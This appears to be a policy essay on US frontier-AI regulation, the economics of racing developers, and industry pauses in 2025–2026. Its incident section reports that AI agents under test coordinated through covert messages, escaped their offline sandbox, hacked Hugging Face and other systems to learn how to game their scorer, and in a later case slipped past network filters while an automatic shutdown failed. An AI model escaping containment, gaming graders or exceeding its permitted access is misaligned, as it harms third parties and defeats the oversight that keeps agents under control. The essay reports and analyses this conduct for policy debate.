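The state laws followed California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 but never became law. It would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a "kill switch" that could completely shut down a model and any copies or modified versions. Companies that rented out computing power would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

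Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

SB 53 came out of that report. It does not require a kill switch. In July 2025 the legislature added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded several technology and business groups as opposed, at least without amendments. The law does little about Newsom's stated reason for the veto. It applies only to very large models, as the vetoed bill did, and its main duties fall only on companies with more than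 $500 million in revenue. The burden on industry was probably the more important objection.

New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a company to pay at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that. In July 2026, by contrast, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits.

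All three laws use SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. They also share its core duties, which require a company to publish and follow a safety plan and to issue a report with each new model. The table gives the main differences, mostly from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
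|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
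| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Because the penalties are so small, the laws will work mainly through publicity and the companies' wish to be seen obeying them.

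The Illinois audit is also limited in scope. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, can see its unredacted documents, and must judge whether it has substantially complied with the act. That mostly means checking whether the company followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

Even so, these laws reach well beyond the three states that passed them. A developer can hardly sell one model in California and another in Ohio, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard". American companies that sell in Europe have also had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, including risk assessment and incident reporting for the largest models. Developers were therefore under some restraint throughout the period and knew that more was coming. But of the three state laws, only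 SB 53 was in force before the federal policy changed.

### What people predicted and what happened

Supporters of the federal policy predicted that regulation would drive away investment and make the United States lose its lead. In Nextgov/FCW's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), Adam Thierer pointed to Europe, where he thought heavy rules had held back the AI industry. Supporters of the moratorium worried most about state laws. Reason warned after the vote that nearly 100 state AI laws would stay in force and that nearly 1,000 more were pending.

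Critics expected harm to ordinary people. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also quoted by Nextgov/FCW, said the stakes were too high to shrug off the risks when AI decides who gets a job or a loan. Cantwell talked about deepfakes and robocalls. Others worried that companies would neglect catastrophic risks unless they were required to address them.

Investment boomed. Trump's December order credits his administration's policies with "trillions of dollars of investments", but that figure is the administration's own. Company accounts, which are better evidence, show that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose by more than half in 2024, while Biden's order was in force, and by a similar proportion in 2025. If the repeal had released investment that regulation was holding back, growth should have jumped in 2025. The policy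 may have reassured investors about the future, but it deserves little credit for a boom that was already under way. The boom continued after the moratorium failed and SB 53 passed, which is evidence against the gloomier warnings about the states. It is weaker evidence about heavier state laws, which companies have not yet had to comply with.

Companies also released models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 the following June. The case for crediting the repeal of Biden's order is even weaker here, because the order required companies to file reports but never to delay a release. The federal government first delayed American models in June 2026, despite the Trump administration's promise not to interfere.

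The United States kept its lead in AI, but it already had that lead before 2025, along with most of the money and the advanced chips. Washington had been restricting China's access to those chips since 2022. The lead was never very secure. DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors, on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A heavy licensing system might have narrowed the lead somewhat, but nobody tried one, so its effect is unknown. RANE, a risk consultancy, similarly warns that the government's later limits on releases could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell abroad.

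Safety practice was poor, though it did not collapse. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another group graded companies on the safety promises they had made in Seoul in 2024, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. These are harsh grades from organisations that want stricter rules, but the missing tests are documented. Meanwhile, voluntary cooperation with the government grew. By spring 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release.

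It would be unfair to blame the repeal for most of this, because the companies had made their promises, and begun to fall short of them, under Biden. But the repeal did remove the only federal duty to tell the government about dangerous test results, and nothing in American law replaced it until SB 53 took effect, which is the critics' strongest point.

The evidence on incidents is limited. There was no engineered pandemic, and no AI system escaped for good. But sixteen months without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of one were 5% a year, such a period would usually pass without any. There were serious misuses. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Biden's order would not have prevented this, because it set no limits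 on what a released model could do. Nobody has a good count of smaller incidents. SB 53 keeps companies' reports confidential, and California's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

Public attitudes toward AI barely changed. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% were in 2025. Americans had become wary before the policy began, and deregulation seems to have neither reassured them nor made them much more anxious.

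All these comparisons are weak evidence because the policy removed very little. Removing a reporting requirement could never have had large effects on investment or the speed of releases, whichever side was right about strict regulation. The government's response when a dangerous model appeared is more useful evidence.

### Why the administration changed course

That model was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff listened to him, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The administration had spent a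 year attacking regulation, yet this standard was stricter than anything in Biden's order.

Minimal federal restraint did not last. A draft order with some compulsory elements and a government review of up to 90 days was ready by mid-May, but Trump dropped it after technology executives lobbied against it, CPO Magazine reports. The June order made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days at most. CIO Dive still called the order "a striking about-face", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked on his first day. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

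### Did waiting help?

A supporter of minimal restraint can call this a success. The government waited until it could see a particular danger, then targeted it. Biden's order used computing power as a rough stand-in for risk, whereas Trump's uses a test of hacking ability, which is closer to what worries officials. Nobody could have designed that test well in 2023. Anthropic discovered the problem itself and held the model back, so the wait did not end in disaster. Federal delay also gave the states time to find out which rules legislators and companies would accept, and CSIS thinks Congress should learn from them.

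I find parts of this persuasive, but the story has a hole in it.

The government had already identified AI-enabled cyberattacks as a danger. Biden's 2023 order asked for the results of tests on finding and exploiting software flaws, and Trump's action plan named cyberattacks in July 2025. Officials learned from Mythos how soon the danger would arrive, which they might have learned earlier from regular developer reports. State AI regulation offers lessons only because the states ignored a federal campaign to stop it.

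The less favorable account is that the government had used the time badly. In June, Axios described its approach as a "shadow AI policy", with case-by-case interventions and few published standards. Sacks had stepped back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and a senior adviser to the national cyber director were about to leave. The director was in a dispute with Bessent over who should lead the response. Companies could not easily tell what officials wanted from them. Specialists at IAPS, an AI policy research institute, noted that the June order did not explain which factors would determine whether a model was covered.

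Keeping Biden's order would have solved only part of this. It gave the government no power to block a release, and Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law under either president. CAISI had already done some of the preparation the action plan asked for by putting testing agreements in place before the June order.

The administration's record is mixed on staff and bad on criteria and legal authority. Waiting for better knowledge is a poor excuse for the bad record. Officials could have published in advance which test results would worry them and how they would respond, without restricting any models in the meantime. They could also have asked Congress for a narrow emergency power with a right of appeal. Instead, when they decided in June that two models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, they used export controls. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI and opposes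 heavy regulation, told Axios that it had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly".

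## Why competing developers may take more risk than the public would accept

When a government adds no rules, each developer decides how careful to be. The main argument for binding rules is that a developer can make a sensible decision from its own point of view, without anyone there being greedy or careless, and still take more risk than the public would want. This has two causes, which people often conflate: a company bears only part of the harm if its system fails, and a company that takes its time may lose to a faster competitor.

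### Who pays when a system fails

Economists call harm that a business does to outsiders an externality. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the pollution harms people downstream. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, externalities make firms adopt a risky technology too fast. An AI developer also harms outsiders if its system shuts down hospitals or helps someone start an epidemic. Most of the victims may never have been its customers, and the company can lose no more than what it owns, however much damage it causes.

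Suppose a precaution costs C, counting the delay as well as the money. By the same test as for delay, the public would want the company to take it if

Δp × L > C

The company counts only K, the most it can lose, instead of the whole loss L. In an invented example, a precaution costs $3 billion and lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The company is worth $200 billion. The public would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so the precaution is worth more than three times its cost. The company would avoid an expected loss of only $2 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution.

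The benefits of AI, like its harms, spill over to outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. If AI developers are similar, they have too little reason both to build new models and to make them safe, and left alone they might even move too slowly.

The public benefits from AI as a whole, but much less from one company being first. If one company releases a model in March and a rival releases an equally good one in April, the public gains a month's use from the earlier release, while the first company may gain customers and investors for years. A company that stops to run more tests mostly gives up this private reward for a small lead, in which the public has little stake.

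### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the second cause into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Capability (c). Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
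- Safety (s). Each team chooses a level between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, complete safety.
- The winner. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Every precaution therefore costs a team some ground.
- Disaster. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- The cost of losing. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

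Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. They start with complete safety, so each wins half the time and there are no disasters.

Now one team cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. In exchange it accepts a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, and the other team does the same sum. As they keep cutting, victory becomes less valuable, because it is more likely to end in disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, a further cut gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, and both teams stop. With n teams, the stopping point is

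s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The race now ends in disaster half the time. Each team still has a 50% chance of finishing first, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. For someone outside the race who didn't care which team succeeded, the chance of success has fallen from 100% to 50%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but its precautions depend on the size of its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and keeps its safety at 0.8, the weaker team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below 0.5. The weaker team will do so, because a nearly even chance of success is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to drop to 0.3, where its rival could win only by abandoning every precaution. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster, and a smaller lead makes disaster more likely.

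In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability, and strong teams take more precautions than weak ones. The table gives values calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the total probability of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
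| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With hostility between teams (e) at 1 and the importance of skill (µ) at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Less hostility always makes the race safer.

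Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when no team knows who is ahead. This seems to count against more openness among AI companies, but the teams in the model can learn only about each other's capabilities, not their precautions. Companies that could check one another's precautions might agree to keep them. The paper recommends agreements and building trust, and warns that secrecy can get in the way of both.

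### How the real industry differs

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race that ends with one winner, while real companies overtake one another every few weeks and the company in second place still has customers. Losing one round therefore matters less than the model assumes, but there are many more rounds. The model would fit better if recursive self-improvement let a company make a lead of a few months permanent, so people who expect that have more reason to fear a race.

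In the model, a failure is also total and comes without warning. Real AI systems can fail in small ways first, and companies can learn from those failures. Some safety work doesn't slow a company down, since customers will pay more for an AI system that reliably follows instructions.

The model also has no bystanders, so a single team with no rivals would take every precaution. The real situation is worse, because even a company with no rivals would be taking risks partly with other people's lives and property. Merging the developers might end the race, but the merged company would still not bear all the harm it might cause.

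Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. They call lightly regulated private development "extremely unsafe", partly because companies would race. But they rate the risk of losing control just as high if the US government ran a single project to beat other countries. In the race model's terms, such a project would reduce the number of teams but might increase the enmity between them.

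### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. The best accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt at the safety group Redwood Research.

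OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exam called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The exam has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of them correctly, and some of those may have no solution. On 8 July OpenAI started a new round with tens of thousands of agents, some of them running an unreleased research model. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access, and allowed some of them far more computing time than its customers can buy.

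About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, although people often describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, and they expected the scorer to notice. But the scorer OpenAI was using didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack added nothing to their scores.

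Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, but many others joined even though they wrote that it was out of bounds.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and took over a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the economic damage minimal. But he worries about a more capable swarm behaving the same way. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months one could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

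OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the trouble in early July did not understand what was happening.

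OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented the attack. When it later ran the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to break into infrastructure during the exam could fall more than a hundredfold. It also had a monitoring system that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI used neither on these tests. It had a reason to relax some safeguards, since a test can't show what a model can do if something stops the model from trying, but that reason doesn't apply to leaving out the monitor.

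This fits the externality argument well, because OpenAI protected its paying customers better than it protected strangers on the internet. It is weaker evidence of a race. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and a company with no rivals could make the same mistake.

The public knows all this largely because OpenAI chose to cooperate, and a company with more to hide could have kept investigators out. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unedited transcripts. OpenAI limited them mostly to one week of events and could remove anything confidential from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the report. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail.

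### OpenAI's two pauses

The best reply to the argument so far is that developers can restrain themselves, as OpenAI did. In late July it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

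OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work needs, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. After an alarm of the most serious kind, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

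A month later, on 20 September, an agent got out again while OpenAI was training it to search for information in a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network's filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

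This time OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

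OpenAI described the cost and delay of the first pause as "great", and later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The race model doesn't allow for a company becoming more careful after a bad scare, so it is too pessimistic on this point.

But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken out, and it decided for itself when to resume. It also kept releasing products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rates Astra as the company's first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, between the two pauses.

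No other leading company is known to have paused its training in response. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

### Whether the incident was a fluke

A sceptic can say that OpenAI created conditions that don't arise when an ordinary user asks for help with a spreadsheet. It gave agents tasks that might be impossible, a great deal of time and a reason to hack, and turned off the safeguards it gives its customers. The incident also involved a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and an even smaller share of all agents that companies were running that summer.

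Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more cases in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some cases affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Amodei describes the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere as similar but less severe. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

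OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company let some of its staff use. The model misbehaved in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. The cautious release worked, but the company's tests had made the model look safer than it was.

These reports can't establish how often agent runs go wrong, because nobody has published the number of runs that went smoothly, and a company that investigates itself thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't. They do show that the problem isn't limited to one company or one exam. The 2026 incidents were all small, so they don't show whether a much more capable model would cause much more damage.

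### Evidence from inside the companies

If competition makes companies less careful, their employees should be among the first to notice. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

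Two resignations from companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence by themselves, and people who leave in protest are rarely typical. Evan Hubinger's view is harder to attribute to a grievance, because Hubinger stayed at Anthropic as its alignment science lead, working on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. According to the same newsletter, Hubinger personally estimates that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, but considers current models low-risk.

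Hubinger's figure is a judgement about the whole industry that nobody can check against past cases, but it can be compared with the limits in Charles Jones's model. If extra wealth adds little to wellbeing (γ = 2), a 10% risk is too high to accept for faster growth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. People who believe the estimate can still work at a frontier developer in good conscience because they think others would build the technology anyway and do it worse, but if everyone reasons this way, every developer keeps building.

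The companies' written promises are more direct evidence of competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall to see the document updated. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its rules for using its models.

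Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the reasoning the race model describes. Because Anthropic has talked about safety more than any other company, its retreat is better evidence for the model than the same step by a less cautious rival would be. Anthropic says its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed.

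Since the summer, most of the changes have tightened companies' safety commitments. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company that loosened a promise in February can tighten it in September just as easily, and this ease of revision is a large part of the case for putting some of these promises into law.

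### What reputation, liability and customers can do

Companies have their own reasons to be safe. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to keep people confident in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful one can still make money. He hasn't given up on the idea, but he now thinks the industry also has to slow down.

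Customers reward the safety they can see. A company whose chatbot leaked a client's files would soon lose that client, which is probably why OpenAI's public products had much better protection than its internal tests. It is less clear that customers punish harm to other people. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that less than two months after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, demand for Astra was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

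Lawsuits could have worked well in this case because the victim was known, the company admitted responsibility, and it could easily afford to pay for the damage. The limits of liability would matter much more in the far worse attack that worries Amodei.

Reputation is also a limited incentive for caution, because companies share it. A disaster at one developer would make the public distrust all of them, so each has an interest in its rivals' precautions but gets only part of the benefit of its own. Developers may accept common rules for this reason. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gives a related reason, which is that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

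A rule would not necessarily help. OpenAI was already under a transparency rule in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May, explains how the company assesses and limits the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

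## Whether companies and countries can slow down together

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and said afterwards that pausing had put it at a disadvantage. The usual objection to a single developer holding back is that it loses customers and investors while its rivals carry on, and someone less careful builds the same technology almost as soon. People make the same objection about countries, with China as the rival. If everyone slowed down at once, nobody would lose ground, but the parties would have to agree on a limit and be able to tell whether the others were keeping to it.

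### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later had 1,324, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech.

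The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, but Meta did not. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Nolan describes the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for so many competitors to sign. A government that wanted to act on the letter would still have to decide what to measure and when to slow down.

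Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." That criticism is fair to Amodei, but not to an engineer with no say over the schedule. The signers' answer was that no company or country will slow down alone. Anthropic weakened that answer four months later by slowing down a little on its own.

### Amodei's two essays

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from such simple ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September 2026 he wrote that he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and how fast AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer. He believes that an extra year or two before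 models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on safety research.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company admits a team of these outside assessors. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
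2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and "Washington called it a hoax", according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

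The second essay came out on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier instead. Parekh sets out its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, not only at release, and disclose serious incidents.
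- The government or licensed outsiders test the models, and can block both releases and internal training.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits for a set period before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that had obeyed the federal law could still be sued for carelessness.

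Anthropic also took some steps by itself, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and said no incident had prompted the delay. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

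The last of the five principles is the vaguest. An evaluator applying it would have to judge whether safety had kept up with capability. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new capability metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but there is no comparable metric for safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but he considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate" for AI far beyond human ability. If he is right, a company that sets a good example while racing ahead is still making things worse.

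### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, during which its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research into stronger models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month.

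The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

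Both results are too high, however, because research doesn't stop during the wait. The staff carry on with the previous model and lose only the additional speed the new one would have given them. The real delay for each generation is

delay = W × (1 − v₁ / v₂)

where W is the length of the wait, v₁ is the speed of research with the old model and v₂ the speed with the new one. The table uses invented speeds.

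| Speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore delays progress only slightly while each model is only somewhat more useful to researchers than the last, but by nearly its full length once self-improvement takes off. That suits a rule against runaway self-improvement, but it looks like a weak way to gain a year or two unless the agency lengthens the wait. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. That figure covers all the AI Anthropic uses, so the speedup from one model to the next is presumably smaller.

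Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied to him.

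Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped, it would directly delay the frontier by a few months at most, and only if it was in the lead. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on whether seeing a leading company give up a fortune would persuade governments to stop the others.

### The White House Accord

The US government's own response was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The text takes up a single page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

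1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
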